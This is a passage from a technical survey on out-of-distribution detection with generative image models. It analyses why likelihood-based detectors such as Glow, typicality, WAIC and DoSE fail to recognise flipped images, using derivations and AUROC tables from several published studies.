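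Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, attribute the reversal to errors in the model instead. They think it reasonable to assume that a house number would never appear in CIFAR-10, however many images one collected. A perfect model would then give every house number a probability of zero, and the divergence would be infinite, so no difference in entropy could offset it. On this view the reversal is an estimation error, though possibly a very small one. In their example the ID data are spread evenly over $10^6$ possible images and the OOD data over $10^4$ others. A model that moves 1% of its probability from the ID images to the OOD images makes each OOD image slightly more likely than any ID image. The average negative log-likelihood of the ID data rises only from 13.8155 to 13.8255.

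The two explanations are more compatible than they first seem. Low-entropy data occupy few possible images, so a little misplaced probability can give each one a high likelihood. *Entropic Issues* also concedes that poor fit may contribute, since real models do not show the infinite divergence.

### Raising the entropy with noise

*Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* reports experiments that change the entropy directly. In one, the researchers added Gaussian noise to the SVHN images only and scored them with a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10. The AUROC rose from far below chance to nearly 100% once the noise's standard deviation exceeded about 0.01.

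A working detector cannot add noise only to the OOD images, because it has yet to identify them. The paper's method, semantic proportional entropy manipulation (SPEM), instead sets the amount of noise by each image's similarity to the training images. It extracts features from each image with a ResNet-152 classifier pretrained on ImageNet, then finds the highest cosine similarity $\lambda$ between the test image's features and those of any training image. SPEM adds noise with standard deviation $0.4(1-\lambda)$ to the test image and computes the noisy image's likelihood under a normalizing flow. Unfamiliar images get more noise and therefore a lower likelihood.

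When ResFlow, a flow model, was trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on SVHN, the AUROC rose from 2.6% for plain likelihood to 99.2% for SPEM. But the similarity $\lambda$ alone reached 99.5%, and a variant that gives the flow only the noise reached 99.4%. These results are good evidence that entropy drives the likelihood ordering, but much weaker evidence that the flow contributes to detection, since in the noise-only variant it does little more than measure how strong the noise is.

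To show that the flow contributes, the paper uses simulated similarities that separate ID from OOD only moderately, with an AUROC of about 76%. SPEM reached 78% to 82%. However, SVHN was the ID dataset in this test, and plain likelihood already scores above 99% on the same pairs, so the poorly targeted noise had destroyed most of the separation that likelihood provides.

The researchers also tested SPEM on distorted handwritten digits, with normal digits as the ID data. It detected fog and several kinds of noise with AUROCs above 99%, but reached only 61.8% for rotated digits and 70.3% for shifted ones. The researchers attribute the difference to entropy, which geometric changes mostly preserve. Similarity alone gave 62.0% and 70.7%, so the ResNet features were also poor at picking out these digits. The paper does not test flips, but the same two problems would apply. A flip adds no entropy,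 and SPEM would add extra noise only if the pretrained features made the flipped image look unfamiliar.

### Why entropy cannot explain failure on flips

Let $F$ be the vertical flip, so that the flipped data have the distribution $q(x)=p(Fx)$. A flip pairs every image with exactly one other (or with itself), and because it only reorders the pixels it neither stretches nor squeezes the space of images. Therefore the two datasets have exactly the same entropy, $H(q)=H(p)$. The second bracket disappears, leaving

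$$\mathbb{E}_{p}[\log m(x)]-\mathbb{E}_{p}[\log m(Fx)] = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,m)-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,m).$$

For a perfect model, $m=p$, the right-hand side is $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)$. Unless the flipped images have the same distribution as the originals, this divergence is positive, so the model assigns flipped images a lower log-likelihood on average.

In a dataset of two-pixel images, 90% have the light pixel on top and 10% have the dark one on top. Flipping the images swaps these percentages, so both datasets have an entropy of 0.47 bits. A model that perfectly matches the original distribution gives the original images an average log-likelihood of −0.47 bits and the flipped images −3.00 bits. The difference of about 2.5 bits is the KL divergence between the two distributions.

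The prediction holds for whole distributions of scores as well as for averages. Consider the set of all images whose density under $p$ exceeds some level $t$. No other set of the same volume contains more of the ID probability. The flipped version of this set has the same volume, so it contains at most as much. A perfect model therefore flags at least as large a share of flipped images as of originals at every threshold, and its AUROC is above 50% unless the data are symmetric. It cannot produce a reversal like the one seen with CIFAR-10 and SVHN, so a model whose AUROC on flips is reliably below 50% does not match $p$.

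It does not have to be very wrong to fail, though. A flipped dataset occupies exactly as many possible images as the original, so the 1% of misplaced probability in the example of Zhang and colleagues would not be enough. If a dataset and its flip had no images in common, the model would have to move half of its probability to the flipped images. That sounds like a gross error. But consider the model

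$$m(x)=\tfrac12\,p(x)+\tfrac12\,p(Fx),$$

which gives every image and its flip the same likelihood and so cannot separate them at all. Since $m(x)$ is never less than half of $p(x)$, the cost of this error is at most one bit per image. Glow spends about 10,600 bits on an average CIFAR-10 image.

Once a model has captured everything else about its images, learning which way up they go can improve its average log-likelihood by at most one bit per image. Maximum-likelihood training therefore puts very little pressure on a model to learn orientation. A model can come within 0.0004 bits per dimension of the best possible likelihood and still do no better than chance at detecting flipped images, so the theorem about perfect models, though correct, doesn't extend to very good ones.

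### Converting AUROCs into gaps

A nearly flip-symmetric model produces a small gap, and the detector has to find that gap among large differences between ordinary images. Suppose the log-likelihoods of originals and flipped images both follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation $s$, and that the means differ by $g$. The difference between a random original and a random flipped image is then normal with mean $g$ and standard deviation $\sqrt2\,s$, so

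$$\mathrm{AUROC}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{g}{\sqrt2\,s}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The simulated similarities in the SPEM paper happen to provide a check. Their means were 0.65 and 0.60 and both standard deviations were 0.05, so the formula gives $\Phi(0.707)$, or 76.0%. The measured values were between 75.9% and 76.0%.

Graham and colleagues measured AUROCs of 50.5%, 55.5% and 57.9% when they used Glow's likelihood to detect vertical flips of CIFAR-10, FashionMNIST and CelebA. Solving for the gap gives:

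| Dataset | AUROC for vertical flips | Gap between the means |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50.5% | about 0.02 $s$ |
| FashionMNIST | 55.5% | about 0.20 $s$ |
| CelebA | 57.9% | about 0.28 $s$ |

An AUROC of 90% would require a gap of 1.8 $s$, more than six times the CelebA gap and about a hundred times the CIFAR-10 gap. Real log-likelihoods are not exactly normal, so these conversions are rough. All three gaps are positive, as the theory predicts for a good enough model, but they are small compared with the spread.

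A complexity correction leaves the mean gap almost unchanged, but it could reduce the spread of scores. *Entropic Issues* explains the success of such corrections by showing that the entropy of the incoming data cancels on average, but flipping creates no entropy difference to cancel. If complexity accounts for much of the variation between images, however, subtracting it narrows the distribution of scores, and the same gap then produces a higher AUROC.

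The correlations that Serrà and colleagues measured between compressed size and log-likelihood indicate how much correcting for compressed size might help. With a correlation of $r$, the best linear correction shrinks the spread of log-likelihoods to $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ times its original size. For CIFAR-10 models $r$ was between −0.90 and −0.96, which would leave 28% to 44% of the spread and raise the AUROC on flips from 50.5% to between 51% and 52%. For FashionMNIST, $r$ was about −0.77, which would raise the AUROC from 55.5% to about 59%. The correlations may well be weaker within a single dataset, and the published score uses a fixed weight instead of the best one, so we shouldn't expect this kind of correction to make likelihood good at detecting flips.

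### The best test for a known flip

A much better way to remove the spread is to compare each image with its own flip. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a basic result in statistics, says that when both distributions are known, the ratio of their probabilities gives the highest detection rate at every false-alarm rate. Zhang and colleagues use it to show that this ratio also achieves the highest possible AUROC. For flips, $q(x)=p(Fx)$, so the best score is

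$$R(x)=\log p(x)-\log p(Fx),$$

with low values indicating a flipped image. A complicated photograph has a low likelihood either way up, and the subtraction removes that shared part. Suppose flipping lowers every image's log-likelihood by exactly 1, while the images themselves differ by thousands. Plain likelihood is then close to 50%, but $R$ is +1 for every original and −1 for every flipped image, which is perfect separation.

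Very small gaps are enough for this test. Over the ID data, $p(Fx)/p(x)$ averages exactly 1 when $p$ is positive everywhere. If $R$ has a normal distribution, this forces its variance to be twice its mean, and the AUROC works out as

$$\mathrm{AUROC}=\Phi(\sqrt g),$$

with $g$ the mean gap in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). A gap of 4 nats gives 97.7%. Spread over the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image, 4 nats is less than 0.002 bits per dimension. Papers usually report likelihoods to two or three decimals, so a perfect model could have almost all the information needed to recognise flips and show hardly any sign of it in its reported averages.

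A version of $R$ can be computed from any likelihood model by evaluating the model twice. Its value depends on how asymmetric the model is. For the symmetric mixture above, $R$ is zero for every image, and for a nearly symmetric model it may consist mostly of estimation error. The score is also useful only for detecting flips, and can't reliably identify a house number or a noisy picture as out-of-distribution. The "stirring" method of Umapathi and colleagues is related but more general, and six of its seven comparisons are unnecessary for a known vertical flip.

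Zhang and colleagues use the same lemma to show that a wrong model can detect OOD data better than the true distribution can. To demonstrate this on data with a known density, they treated a pretrained Glow model as the true distribution and trained a second Glow on 40,000 of its samples. The second model fitted worse, at 3.67 bits per dimension against 3.45 for the true one, but it detected CelebA images with an AUROC of 98%, compared with 96% for the true density. The ideal "wrong" model has a density proportional to $p(x)/q(x)$. For flips, that model would rank images by how clearly they show their orientation, regardless of how common they are.

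### The limit set by the data

Some images look the same either way up, or nearly so, and no detector can do anything about those. The total variation distance $T$ between the originals and their flips measures how much room is left. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one set of images, so it is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. Whatever set of images a detector flags, its detection rate can exceed its false-alarm rate by at most $T$:

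$$\mathrm{TPR}\le\min(1,\ \mathrm{FPR}+T).$$

Here TPR is the share of flipped images flagged and FPR the share of originals wrongly flagged. The area under this limiting curve gives a ceiling on the AUROC of any detector that scores one image at a time:

$$\mathrm{AUROC}\le \tfrac12+T-\tfrac{T^2}{2}.$$

The ceiling equals the AUROC that the best detector would reach if a share $T$ of the originals were unmistakably upright, the same share of the flipped images were unmistakably flipped, and the rest were completely ambiguous. The detector would have to guess only when a randomly chosen original and a randomly chosen flipped image were both ambiguous, which happens with probability $(1-T)^2$. Half of those guesses would be wrong, so the AUROC would be $1-(1-T)^2/2$. If the orientation of half the images is unmistakable, the ceiling is 87.5%. For perfectly symmetric data, $T=0$ and the ceiling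 is 50%.

On some data, no detector can reach the ceiling. In the two-pixel example, $T$ is 0.8 and the ceiling is 98%, but the best possible AUROC is 90% because neither picture shows for certain whether it was flipped. The best possible AUROC always lies between $\tfrac12+\tfrac T2$ and the ceiling.

Conversely, if any detector achieves an AUROC of $A$, then $T\ge 1-\sqrt{2(1-A)}$. Graham and colleagues' diffusion-based detector reached 93.3% on vertically flipped CelebA portraits, so $T$ is at least about 0.63 for that dataset. Symmetry in the portraits therefore cannot explain why Glow's likelihood reached only 57.9%.

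### The typicality test

The most common alternative to plain likelihood still computes the likelihood but interprets it differently. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) starts from the idea that the most likely inputs are often ones that a model would almost never produce. A standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions has its highest density at the centre, but nearly all of its samples lie about $\sqrt{3072}\approx55$ away from it. An input near the centre would therefore be suspicious despite its very high likelihood.

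A batch of $M$ inputs is typical of the model if its average negative log-likelihood is close to the model's entropy:

$$\left|\,-\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}\log m(x_i)-H(m)\right|\le\epsilon .$$

Nalisnick and colleagues estimated $H(m)$ as the average negative log-likelihood over the training set. To choose $\epsilon$, they repeatedly drew batches from held-out ID data and measured how far each batch's average was from this estimate. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of SVHN batches of two images and all batches of ten, with about 1% false alarms. A test that flagged only low likelihoods would have missed the SVHN batches because Glow tends to assign SVHN images higher likelihoods than CIFAR-10 images.

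The test uses only the log-likelihood, so it fails when in-distribution and out-of-distribution log-likelihoods have the same distribution. Nalisnick and colleagues found this with Glow trained on CelebA and tested on CIFAR-10. The log-likelihood histograms of the two datasets peaked at nearly the same value, and the CIFAR-10 images as a whole were even closer to the training average than the CelebA test images were.

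Flipped images come close to the same situation, and the typicality test makes poor use even of the small gap that exists. Because it flags both tails, a slight downward shift makes some flipped images look more abnormal and others less so. Under the assumption of equal normal spreads, if plain likelihood has an AUROC of $A$, the single-image typicality test has

$$A^2+(1-A)^2 .$$

For CelebA, where $A=0.579$, the formula gives 51.2%, the same value Graham and colleagues measured. It gives 50.0% for CIFAR-10, also as measured, and 50.6% for FashionMNIST, where the measured value is 51.2%.

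Detection should improve with batches if a fault has flipped every image in them. Averaging over 100 independent images divides the spread by ten. The predicted AUROC of the typicality test then rises to about 95% for CelebA but stays near 50% for CIFAR-10, where the gap is only 0.02 $s$.

### Blind spots of a single score

Typicality's failure on equal likelihoods is one case of a general limit. Zhang and colleagues proved that every OOD score, even one computed from the exact $p$, is useless against some OOD distributions. In the proof, they take a group of different images with the same score and move probability from some of them to others. This changes the distribution of images but not the distribution of scores, so any threshold flags ID and OOD images at the same rate.

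Their illustration uses a two-dimensional Gaussian centred at zero, with log-density as the score. They reflect every point in the upper-left quadrant into the lower-left, and every point in the lower-right into the upper-right, which leaves half of the plane empty. The log-density depends only on distance from the centre, which reflection preserves, so every point keeps its score and the change cannot be detected from the scores.

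The theorem assumes only that, over some range of scores, different images can have the same score, which is true of practically every image detector. It shows that undetectable distributions exist, but not that flipped images are among them. Flipped images are undetectable with a score that is exactly the same for an image and its flip, such as SVD complexity. The true log-density can detect them unless the data are symmetric, because it is lower for flipped images. A trained model that is nearly flip-symmetric falls between these two cases, and how close it comes to missing flipped images entirely has to be measured.

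Jaziri and colleagues extend the result by showing that, under the same assumption, there are always two different OOD distributions that produce the same scores as the ID data. They construct them by shifting different amounts of probability between images that share a score. For example, SVD complexity has the same distribution for upright, vertically flipped and horizontally flipped photographs, so an operator cannot use it to determine whether an image is flipped or in which direction.

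Jaziri and colleagues take this as a reason to combine many statistics instead of relying on one. Doing so shrinks the blind spot but doesn't remove it, because the same construction works for a list of numbers as long as different images can share the whole list. Adding statistics helps detect flipped images only if at least one of them depends on layout.

### Perfect densities and the choice of coordinates

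Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, question whether density is the right quantity for detecting outliers. A density is probability per unit of volume, so it depends on the coordinates that describe the data. Re-encoding the images with an invertible function divides their density by the same kind of volume factor that appears in the likelihood of a normalizing flow. Stretching a region therefore lowers its density, although the images in it are as common as before. Le Lan and Dinh argue that an image's status as an outlier should not depend on its encoding. They show that for almost any ranking of images, stretching a single coordinate can give an encoding in which the true density produces that ranking. Another encoding makes the density constant everywhere, so neither the likelihood test nor the typicality test can tell images apart.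 Fixing the overall distribution in advance does not solve the problem, because some re-encodings preserve it while swapping the densities of a chosen inlier and a chosen outlier.

The argument assumes continuous data with a density above zero everywhere, so it applies to flows such as Glow, which use densities. Digital images, however, have whole-number pixel values, and models such as PixelCNN give them probabilities, which re-encoding cannot change. Le Lan and Dinh acknowledge that their construction does not apply directly to discrete data, but they point out that the choice of categories raises a similar problem.

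Whether a perfect model scores flipped images lower depends on the encoding. The proof that it does relies on the flip preserving volume, which is true in ordinary pixel coordinates. It is also true if the encoding changes every pixel's brightness scale in the same way, as gamma correction does, because the volume factor is then a product over all pixels, which doesn't change when they are reordered. An encoding that stretches only the top rows would change the densities of an image and its flip by different factors, which could remove or reverse the gap between them. Nobody would normally choose such an encoding for photographs, but if a detector measures density in a neural network's features, there is no guarantee that the network treats the two orientations alike.

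The ratio test $p(x)/q(x)$ avoids the problem because any re-encoding multiplies both densities at a point by the same factor, which cancels. Le Lan and Dinh recommend ratios for this reason, but note that the user has to specify in advance what anomalies look like. This is easy for a suspected flip, because flipping the training images produces a sample of the anomalies to be detected.

Le Lan and Dinh also dispute Zhang and colleagues' assumption that the ID and OOD distributions have no images in common. They reply that even the slightest Gaussian noise on the images makes both densities positive everywhere. The dispute has little practical effect for flipped images, because a trace of noise would make the distributions formally overlap but would hardly change $T$, which is what limits a detector.

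## Benchmark results for likelihood-based detectors

A generative model can come very close to the best possible likelihood and still fail to tell upright images from flipped ones, so the performance of real models has to be measured. In *WAIC, but Why?*, Choi, Jang and Alemi (2018) trained VAEs on MNIST and FashionMNIST and Glow on CIFAR-10, then used each model's likelihood to detect vertical flips of its own test images. The AUROCs were 80.0%, 66.8% and 50.6%, respectively. In 2020, Morningstar and colleagues tested flips of five datasets with six scores, and in 2022 Graham and colleagues repeated most of the comparison on four of those datasets. These older results come from small models and very small images, and newer models may behave differently.

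### How the scores work

Plain likelihood flags images with a low log-likelihood, and the typicality test flags those whose log-likelihood is far from the training average in either direction. Choi and colleagues added a measure of disagreement between models. They trained five models that differed only in their random starting values and combined the results in the Watanabe–Akaike information criterion (WAIC),

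$$\mathrm{WAIC}(x)=\mathbb{E}_\theta[\log p_\theta(x)]-\mathrm{Var}_\theta[\log p_\theta(x)],$$

where $\theta$ runs over the five models. The idea is that a high likelihood for an unfamiliar image may be an accident of one training run. Suppose two images both have an average log-likelihood of −100. If the five values have a standard deviation of 2, the WAIC is −104. If the standard deviation is 5, it is −125, and the image looks more abnormal.

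Choi and colleagues did not expect WAIC to fix the reversal between CIFAR-10 and SVHN, because in a toy Gaussian example it fell steadily with distance from the centre, just as likelihood does. But it detected SVHN with an AUROC of 100%. That figure is unreliable, because Morningstar and colleagues measured 14.3% on the same pair with their own five models, and Graham and colleagues measured 6.0%.

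The background likelihood ratio, which Ren and colleagues proposed in 2019, uses two models. One learns from the normal training images. The other, the background model, learns from copies in which a random share of the pixels has been replaced, 15% in the tests by Morningstar and colleagues. The damage should hide the subject of the picture but leave the general background statistics intact. The score is

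$$\mathrm{LLR}(x)=\log p_{\text{normal}}(x)-\log p_{\text{background}}(x),$$

and subtracting should cancel whatever the two models have in common. Ren and colleagues designed the method for autoregressive models. Morningstar and colleagues applied it to VAEs and Glow, and they suspect that it suits VAEs badly. With a VAE trained on MNIST it gave an AUROC of only 22.8% for pure Gaussian noise, which every other score detected perfectly.

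The density of states estimator (DoSE) is based on the fact that a flow's log-likelihood is the sum of two terms: the log-density of the code $f(x)$ and the correction for stretching. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first term is close to −4,000 for all training images and the second is close to −6,000. An image with −5,000 for each has the usual total of −10,000, so likelihood and typicality tests would both classify it as normal, although both terms are unusual.

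DoSE therefore uses several statistics of each image. For Glow, these are the two terms and their total. For a VAE, there are five, including the reconstruction and KL terms. DoSE records their values on the training images and flags a test image whose values are rare. One version fits a kernel density estimate (KDE), essentially a smoothed histogram, to each statistic and adds up the log-densities. The other rescales the statistics to remove their correlations and uses a one-class support vector machine (SVM), which draws a boundary around the training data. With a Glow model trained on CelebA, the AUROC for detecting CIFAR-10 images was 63.4% for typicality, 86.1% for the KDE version of DoSE and 94.9% for the SVM version.

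DoSE might also do better on flips, because the earlier argument that orientation is worth at most one bit per image applies only to the total log-likelihood. Even if a flow assigns the same total to an image and its flip, training does not require the two terms in that total to match, so the separate terms could in principle still reveal the flip.

### Flips of five datasets

The table gives the AUROCs, in per cent, that Morningstar and colleagues report for vertical flips. They used VAEs for the first two datasets and Glow for the other three.

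| Trained on | Likelihood | WAIC | Typicality | Background ratio | DoSE (KDE) | DoSE (SVM) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 83.8 | 82.1 | 83.7 | 49.9 | 81.8 | 83.0 |
| FashionMNIST | 70.2 | 47.3 | 63.5 | 48.5 | 74.8 | 72.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50.5 | 50.5 | 50.1 | 50.5 | 53.3 | 52.3 |
| SVHN | 50.2 | 50.4 | 50.0 | 50.1 | 51.0 | 51.1 |
| CelebA | 70.6 | 73.4 | 60.2 | 60.6 | 98.3 | 99.8 |

When the OOD images are vertically flipped copies of the CIFAR-10 or SVHN images, every detector, including DoSE, scores close to chance. The same detectors do very well when the OOD images come from a different dataset. The KDE version of DoSE reached 97.3% for SVHN images with the CIFAR-10 model and 98.8% for CIFAR-10 images with the SVHN model, so most of the differences it detects in those tests must be absent when the OOD images are flipped copies of the ID images.

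The tiny advantage over chance on CIFAR-10 is probably real. Three groups trained their own Glow models and measured 50.6%, 50.5% and 50.5% with plain likelihood. If the two sets each had 10,000 independent images, the sampling error near chance would be about 0.4 points, but the actual error is smaller because the flipped images are copies of the originals.

The photographs contain plenty of evidence about which way up they are, but Glow's likelihood hardly reflects it. Choi and colleagues also tested ODIN, a detector that uses a classifier's outputs, and it reached 84.2% on vertical flips of CIFAR-10. By the bound from the previous section, the total variation distance between the originals and their flips is therefore at least about 0.44. Even the discriminator of a generative adversarial network, which learns to tell real images from generated ones, reached 59.2%.

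MNIST is the easiest of the five datasets for plain likelihood, and DoSE brings no improvement there. The symmetry of some digits lowers the highest possible score, but not by enough to explain 83.8%. If the digits 0, 3 and 8 made up 30% of the images and looked exactly the same after a flip, while flips of all the other digits were unmistakable, the highest possible score would be 95.5%.

Horizontal flips of MNIST digits are about as easy to detect as vertical ones, because a mirrored 4 is as wrong as an upside-down one. Likelihood scores 83.9% on the horizontal flips. On FashionMNIST, its score drops from 70.2% for vertical flips to 65.8% for horizontal ones. Choi and colleagues had found the same tendency and pointed out that many trousers and dresses are symmetric. On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, likelihood scores 50.1% and 50.4% for horizontal flips.

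The other corrections are no more dependable on flips than on new datasets. WAIC raised the AUROC for vertical flips of FashionMNIST from 66.8% to 74.0% in the tests by Choi and colleagues, but lowered it from 70.2% to 47.3% in those by Morningstar and colleagues, although both groups used five VAEs. The background ratio was at chance on the first four datasets. With the CIFAR-10 model, its AUROCs were within 0.1 points of those of plain likelihood on both flips and all four other image datasets, so the background model seems to have barely affected the ranking.

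Morningstar and colleagues compare methods by their average rank over all the test pairs, and DoSE comes first with 1.2. Average rank does not reflect the size of the differences between methods. DoSE's lead over WAIC counts the same on flipped house numbers, where it is 51.0% to 50.4%, as on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, where it is 97.3% to 14.3%.

DoSE can only combine the signals in its statistics, but adding more statistics seems to do little harm. When Morningstar and colleagues added 10,000 statistics of pure noise, the AUROC for FashionMNIST against MNIST fell by about one point. Adding a statistic that responded to layout would probably not weaken the detector elsewhere.

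### The same scores and three autoencoders

Graham and colleagues used Glow for all four of their datasets, including FashionMNIST, and added detectors based on reconstruction error. The table gives each detector's AUROC, in per cent, on a dataset other than the training one and on vertical flips. The column headings give the training data and then the two tests.

| Detector | FashionMNIST: MNIST / VFlip | CIFAR-10: SVHN / VFlip | CelebA: SVHN / VFlip | SVHN: CIFAR-10 / VFlip |
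|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 8.5 / 55.5 | 6.1 / 50.5 | 5.9 / 57.9 | 99.0 / 50.2 |
| WAIC | 8.8 / 55.4 | 6.0 / 50.4 | 5.7 / 57.8 | 99.0 / 50.2 |
| Typicality | 81.1 / 51.2 | 88.6 / 50.0 | 88.8 / 51.2 | 97.1 / 50.0 |
| DoSE (SVM) | 98.1 / 67.1 | 96.4 / 51.0 | 99.4 / 69.6 | 98.9 / 50.3 |
| Autoencoder | 75.0 / 59.0 | 3.2 / 50.1 | 2.7 / 53.2 | 99.4 / 49.9 |
| Autoencoder with Mahalanobis distance | 94.9 / 79.5 | 4.5 / 50.9 | 9.6 / 71.6 | 99.3 / 50.6 |
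| Memory-augmented autoencoder | 56.9 / 59.0 | 4.2 / 50.3 | 5.8 / 56.4 | 98.6 / 49.8 |

Plain likelihood does very badly or very well between datasets, but scores about 50% on flipped images. Its score goes from 6.1% to 50.5% with the CIFAR-10 model and from 99.0% to 50.2% with the SVHN model. Typicality corrects the worst reversals between datasets but barely detects flips.

Like likelihood, the plain autoencoder fails badly at detecting SVHN images when trained on CIFAR-10 or CelebA, but it does much better at detecting MNIST digits when trained on FashionMNIST. Graham and colleagues found that autoencoders detect OOD images well when their textures are more complicated than those of the training images and badly when they are simpler, because simple images are easy to reconstruct whatever they show. A flipped photograph has the same textures as the original, so this effect also disappears.

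The memory-augmented autoencoder is designed to prevent such copying. It stores a set of typical codes during training and restricts its decoder to combinations of them. With the recommended settings, this made little difference to the detection of flipped images. The Mahalanobis version helped more. It adds to the reconstruction error a measure of how far the image's code lies from the training codes, allowing for how those codes vary and correlate. On flips, it scored 79.5% for FashionMNIST and 71.6% for CelebA, higher than DoSE on both. It scored only 4.5% on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, so a good result on flips does not guarantee a good result on other out-of-distribution tests.

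A smaller bottleneck improved detection of vertical flips on CelebA and FashionMNIST. Adding a fourth layer to the plain autoencoder, which shrinks its code, raised its AUROC from 53.2% to 68.5% on CelebA and from 59.0% to 71.9% on FashionMNIST. The memory-augmented version, with four layers and a memory of 2,000 codes, reached 80.3% on CelebA. This is probably because a smaller code leaves less room for copying local detail, so the model depends more on what its training images had in common, including their layout. However, the same memory-augmented model fell from 98.6% to 89.3% on SVHN against CIFAR-10, and no setting of these autoencoders exceeded 51.4% on vertical flips of CIFAR-10.

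### Conflicting results on CelebA

The two main comparisons give very different results for portraits. Morningstar and colleagues report that DoSE detected horizontal flips of CelebA with an AUROC of 94.5% or 98.5%, depending on the version. Graham and colleagues got 49.9% with the SVM version. The table compares the two papers' results, in per cent, for plain likelihood and the SVM version of DoSE.

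| Trained on, tested on | Likelihood, Morningstar | Likelihood, Graham | DoSE, Morningstar | DoSE, Graham |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, HFlip | 60.0 | 50.1 | 98.5 | 49.9 |
| CelebA, VFlip | 70.6 | 57.9 | 99.8 | 69.6 |
| CelebA, CIFAR-10 | 40.4 | 67.4 | 94.9 | 84.9 |
| CIFAR-10, CelebA | 91.4 | 52.3 | 99.5 | 54.6 |
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | 6.4 | 6.1 | 95.5 | 96.4 |
| CIFAR-10, VFlip | 50.5 | 50.5 | 52.3 | 51.0 |

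DoSE alone cannot explain the discrepancy, because the results for plain likelihood also differ. On horizontal flips, one reported AUROC is 60.0%, while Graham and colleagues measured 50.1%. If log-likelihoods follow normal distributions with equal spread, the first figure corresponds to a gap of about 0.36 standard deviations between the originals and their mirror images, and the second to a gap of less than 0.01.

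Image size probably does not explain the difference in results. Graham and colleagues resized CelebA to 32×32 pixels. Morningstar and colleagues do not state a size for CelebA, but they paired only datasets with the same dimensions, and they describe a Glow model with 3,072 inputs, which matches a 32×32 image with three colour channels.

Both groups also used similar models, following the Glow design from the typicality paper by Nalisnick and colleagues, with three levels of eight steps and 400 channels in the coupling layers. Morningstar and colleagues trained for 250 epochs (passes through the training data) at a learning rate of 0.001, while Graham and colleagues trained for 100 epochs at half that rate. The two groups also penalised large weights differently. Morningstar and colleagues fitted DoSE to statistics from the training images, while Graham and colleagues used statistics from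 a validation set.

The results for models trained on CIFAR-10 suggest that the research groups prepared their CelebA images differently, perhaps in how they cropped or shrank them. The two papers agree closely on SVHN and on flips, so their Glow models seem to behave alike, but their likelihood AUROCs on CelebA are 91.4% and 52.3%. For the same pair of datasets, Choi and colleagues measured 75.6% and Serrà and colleagues 62.1%. Graham and colleagues used the aligned version of CelebA, whose upright rectangular images can be turned into small squares in more than one way. But none of the published details establishes which step differed, and it isn't obvious why different cropping would make flipped faces so easy to detect.

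An AUROC of 98.5% would mean that the total variation distance between portraits and their mirror images is at least 0.83, so an ideal classifier shown one picture at a time could tell whether it was mirrored in at least 91% of cases. Training an ordinary classifier on mirrored and unmirrored copies of the same image files would show whether that is plausible. Examining what the classifier relied on would show whether the evidence is in the faces or in traces of processing. Until somebody does this, it seems safest not to quote the DoSE figures for flipped portraits as evidence that the method recognises layout.

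### Mirrored training images

Random mirroring during training can also produce a result of 50% on horizontal flips. Many training programs mirror each photograph with a probability of one half to add variety to the dataset. The model then learns from an equal mixture of photographs and mirror images, so the better it fits, the closer its likelihood comes to an AUROC of 50% on horizontal flips. This is the correct result, because mirrored images are now in-distribution, though vertical flips still are not.

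Neither Morningstar and colleagues nor Graham and colleagues mention mirroring, so we can only guess from their results whether they used it in training. Likelihood scored 60.0% on mirrored portraits, so Morningstar and colleagues probably didn't mirror CelebA during training. In the comparison by Graham and colleagues, all seven detectors in the table above scored between 49.9% and 50.1% on horizontal flips of CelebA, even those that did fairly well on vertical ones. Training on mirrored images would produce this pattern, but so would portraits that are nearly symmetric as a collection. On FashionMNIST, the Mahalanobis autoencoder reached 63.0% on horizontal flips, so Graham and colleagues almost certainly didn't train that model on mirrored clothes. They may still have mirrored CelebA, because people often choose such settings separately for each dataset.

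Vertical flips are a safer test than horizontal flips because models are rarely trained on upside-down portraits. A chance-level result on horizontal flips is hard to interpret unless the paper describes how the training images were prepared.

### Position within the frame

VAEs trained on faces do respond to vertical flips, according to Chauhan, Mohan U and colleagues (2021) in *Robust outlier detection by de-biasing VAE likelihoods*. Their method removes two biases from the likelihood. The first concerns brightness. With a common type of decoder, a pixel of brightness $b$ between 0 and 1 contributes at most

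$$b\log b+(1-b)\log(1-b)$$

to the reconstruction term, and it reaches this maximum when the decoder rebuilds it perfectly. The maximum is 0 for a black or white pixel and −0.69 for a mid-grey one, so a perfectly rebuilt grey image still gets a much lower likelihood than a perfectly rebuilt black-and-white one. Chauhan and colleagues subtract this maximum, summed over all pixels, from the log-likelihood. (Their main experiments use a continuous version of the decoder, with a matching correction.)

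The second bias concerns contrast. The correction rescales each image so that its 5th percentile of brightness becomes 0 and its 95th becomes 1. For a model trained on CelebA, the two corrections together raised the AUROC on other image datasets from 47–79% to 85–88%.

Neither step depends on pixel position, so the sum and the percentiles are identical for an image and its flip. The correction therefore cancels in a comparison of the two, like the complexity terms discussed earlier. Any difference in the corrected likelihood must come from the VAE.

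Chauhan and colleagues tested three such models, each on altered images of the kind it was trained on. They flipped CelebA faces vertically, rotated surveillance photographs of cars by 90 degrees, and shifted German traffic signs by up to ten pixels in each direction, wrapping the edges around. In all three tests, the altered images had consistently lower likelihoods than the originals. Chauhan and colleagues plotted the likelihood distributions but did not report AUROCs, so their results can't be ranked against the figures above. The vertical flip is the cleanest of the three tests because the wrap-around shift creates a seam and the rotation exchanges horizontal and vertical structure.

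Chauhan and colleagues describe these results as a failure. They say the VAE was "hoodwinked" into treating familiar images as outliers, which they found especially surprising for the shifted signs because convolutional encoders usually learn to ignore small shifts. Morningstar and colleagues would count the same behaviour as successful detection. This is again the disagreement about covariate shift, and which view is right depends on whether the user wants upside-down faces to be flagged.

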